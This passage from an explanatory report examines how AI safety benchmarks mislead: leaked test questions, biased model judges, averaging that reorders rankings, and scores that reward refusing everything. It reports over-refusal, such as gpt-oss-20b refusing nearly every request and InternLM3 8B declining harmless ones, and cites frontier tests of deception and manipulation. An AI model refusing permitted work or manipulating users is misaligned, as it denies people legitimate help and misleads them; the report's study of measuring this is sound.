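| Balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on safe and on unsafe records | 0.71 |
| Specificity, the accuracy on safe records alone | 0.16 |

The models' answers are the same in every row, but a researcher could use them to report either that safety depends heavily on general ability or that it hardly depends on it at all.

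A model can also score as safe because it lacks ability. AgentHarm, another of the four tests, scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes and doesn't score refusals separately. Llama 3.1 8B scored as the safest of 18 models, at 0.89, compared with 0.78 for Llama 3.1 70B. The smaller model may have refused more often, or it may have tried and failed. If it failed, the test would make larger models look more willing to do harm when they are only more capable.

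### Questions that leak into training data

Many test questions are public, and developers collect training text from the web, so a model may have read the answers in advance. Larger models tend to memorise more of what they read, which means that the same leak can help them more. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions, a share $c$ of all the questions leaked, and the model memorised a share $m$ of the leaked ones. If these are independent, its score is

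$$k+(1-k)\,c\,m$$

If 40% of a test's questions leaked into the training data, two models that each know 40% of the answers could get different scores. A small model that memorised 10% of the leaked answers would score 42%, and a large one that memorised half of them would score 52%. The test would show a 10-point gain in truthfulness from size, even though the large model was no more truthful.

Researchers can check how much results depend on a test by rewriting it. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) modernises the prompts of a 2024 safety test. The same automated judge scored 14 models on both sets of prompts, from 0 for full compliance to 1 for a refusal. The average score was 0.06 lower on the new prompts. DeepSeek V3.2 dropped by 0.20 and Kimi K2 by 0.19, while two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored 1.00 on both sets.

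Drops like these would appear if some models had trained on the old prompts or if the new prompts were harder to refuse. Older models could help separate the two explanations. A model trained before 2024 can't have seen either set, so any drop in its score would have to come from the new prompts being harder.

### Judges that disagree

People rarely mark thousands of answers by hand, so most recent tests use another language model as the judge. Çetin and colleagues warn that their judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, may favour models from its own family, so Gemma's high rank in *OpenEthics* needs to be confirmed with a judge from another company.

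The Huawei team's majority vote of nine verdicts corrects most random mistakes. A judge that errs independently 20% of the time would give the wrong majority verdict only about 2% of the time. But repetition doesn't correct a consistent bias, because the judge would make the same mistake in most of the nine votes. The team's judge, Qwen3Guard, comes from the developer of the Qwen models in the ranking, so it could have such a bias.

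The choice of judge can affect the results more than the choice of model. When Latif and colleagues tested Olmo 3 7B after DPO, SORRY-Bench's own judge labelled at least twice as many answers unsafe as the main judge did. Both judges labelled more answers unsafe after DPO than before it. A comparison between two training stages can therefore point in the same direction under different judges even when the absolute figures differ. This agreement is less likely when comparing model sizes if something that changes with size, such as the length or polish of the answers, affects the judge's ratings.

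### A perfect score for refusing everything

In ADL's test, the outlier gpt-oss-20b scored 99 out of 100, partly because it refused nearly every request, and ADL left it out of most of its results. GPT-5, a closed model designed to give partial, safe answers instead of refusing, scored 75, while its predecessor, GPT-4o, scored 94. The design doesn't fully explain the drop, because ADL also found harmful content in 26% of GPT-5's responses and in none of GPT-4o's. The Huawei ranking, whose attack success rate doesn't penalize refusals of harmless requests, also puts gpt-oss-20b first.

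The remedy is to pair the harmful requests with harmless ones that sound similar, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Suppose four models each receive 100 requests of each kind, with these invented results:

| | Refuses harmful requests | Answers harmless requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Answers everything | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Refuses half at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
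| Careful model | 90% | 95% | 92.5% |

A test with only harmful requests would rank the first model at the top, with a perfect score. The average of the two columns is balanced accuracy, the measure Wang and colleagues calculated for R-Judge. Any model whose answers don't depend on what the request is about gets 50%.

A published score can hide this problem even when the test includes harmless cases. R-Judge's main score, F1, combines precision $P$, the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of unsafe records that the model catches:

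$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A model that labels every record unsafe has perfect recall, and its precision is 52.7%, the share of records that are unsafe. Its F1 is therefore 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.690. Wang and colleagues point out that five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some degree.

Llama 3.1 8B labelled almost every record unsafe. It recognised only 4% of the safe records as safe, and its balanced accuracy was 0.52, barely above chance. Those figures imply an F1 of about 0.70, almost the same as o3-mini's 0.702, although o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records and had a balanced accuracy of 0.76.

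Over-refusal hides a link between size and trustworthiness when small models refuse more, as the smallest Qwen2.5 model did in *OpenEthics*. *DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports how often 14 models refused harmful and harmless requests. InternLM3 8B refused 81% of harmful requests but answered fewer harmless ones than other models. Doubao-Seed-1.6-flash, a closed model, answered every harmless request but refused only 36% of the harmful ones.

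### How an average decides the ranking

*DeepSight* is a testing toolkit from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Besides tests of harmful content, it has nine tests of what it calls frontier risks, including deception, dangerous knowledge and manipulation. The overall frontier score is the plain average of the nine. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, came first with 74.9% but tied for last on manipulation, with a safety rate of 1.1%. GPT-4o came second overall and had the best result on manipulation, 33.3%.

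The ranking changes if manipulation counts for more. These figures follow from the published scores by arithmetic:

| | All tests equal | Manipulation counted twice | Manipulation counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (open) | 74.9 | 67.5 | 61.5 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 73.6 | 69.6 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.2 (closed) | 73.1 | 68.2 | 64.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (open) | 71.3 | 67.2 | 64.0 |

GPT-4o overtakes Kimi once the manipulation test counts 1.36 times as much as each of the other tests. If it counts three times as much, Qwen2.5 72B also overtakes Kimi, so the best open-weight model of the four also depends on how the tests are weighted.

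Even with equal weights, some tests affect the ranking more than others. On one of the nine tests, 13 of the 14 models scored between 94% and 100%, so it hardly separates them. Manipulation scores range from 1% to 33% and affect the ranking much more. No set of weights is correct for everyone, since a company building a sales assistant has more reason to worry about manipulation than a programmer who wants help with code.

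The results depend as much on which tests are chosen as on how they are weighted. On *DeepSight*'s tests of harmful content, Kimi was in the lowest of four groups. Gemma 3 27B, one of the five safest models in the Huawei study, ranked tenth of 14 on the frontier tests.

### What a sound comparison would report

Reporting results for toxicity, bias, truthfulness and robustness separately would let readers decide how much each should count. Wang and colleagues recommend stating what each safety score measures, how the researchers calculated it and which models they tested. Ren and colleagues would also report how each score correlates with general ability.

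The report should also identify the exact version of each model, because "Gemma" can mean a model near the top of *OpenEthics* or one in the lower half. Settings matter as well. ADL's comparison is hard to repeat because, as ADL acknowledges, it didn't report the system prompts or the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words.

To show an effect of size, a study needs models of several sizes from each of several families, with the same post-training where possible. Small samples of unrelated models can be very misleading. Wang and colleagues at first found a strong trade-off between AgentHarm safety and R-Judge specificity, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

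A single model can also account for much of a trend. Zhang and colleagues report that open models above 30 billion parameters averaged 47% on the MASK honesty test, while smaller ones averaged 40%. The test's developers found the opposite trend with training computation. Without Kimi, the larger models average only 43%.

Every score needs a margin of error, and running the same prompt many times shrinks that margin less than it seems to. If a test has $n$ prompts and runs each one $k$ times, the results are worth about as much as

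$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent responses, where $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. ADL collected 100 responses per model from ten prompts. If $\rho$ were 0.8, they would be worth about 12 independent ones, and a measured refusal rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 28 points either way instead of 10. The gap between two models can be more certain than either score, because both faced the same prompts and a difficult prompt tends to lower both results. Adding new prompts would reduce the uncertainty much faster than adding runs.

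Studies should report how often models of each size tested refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. A larger model that refuses fewer of both than a smaller one may only be more willing to answer, whereas one that refuses more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones is better at telling them apart.
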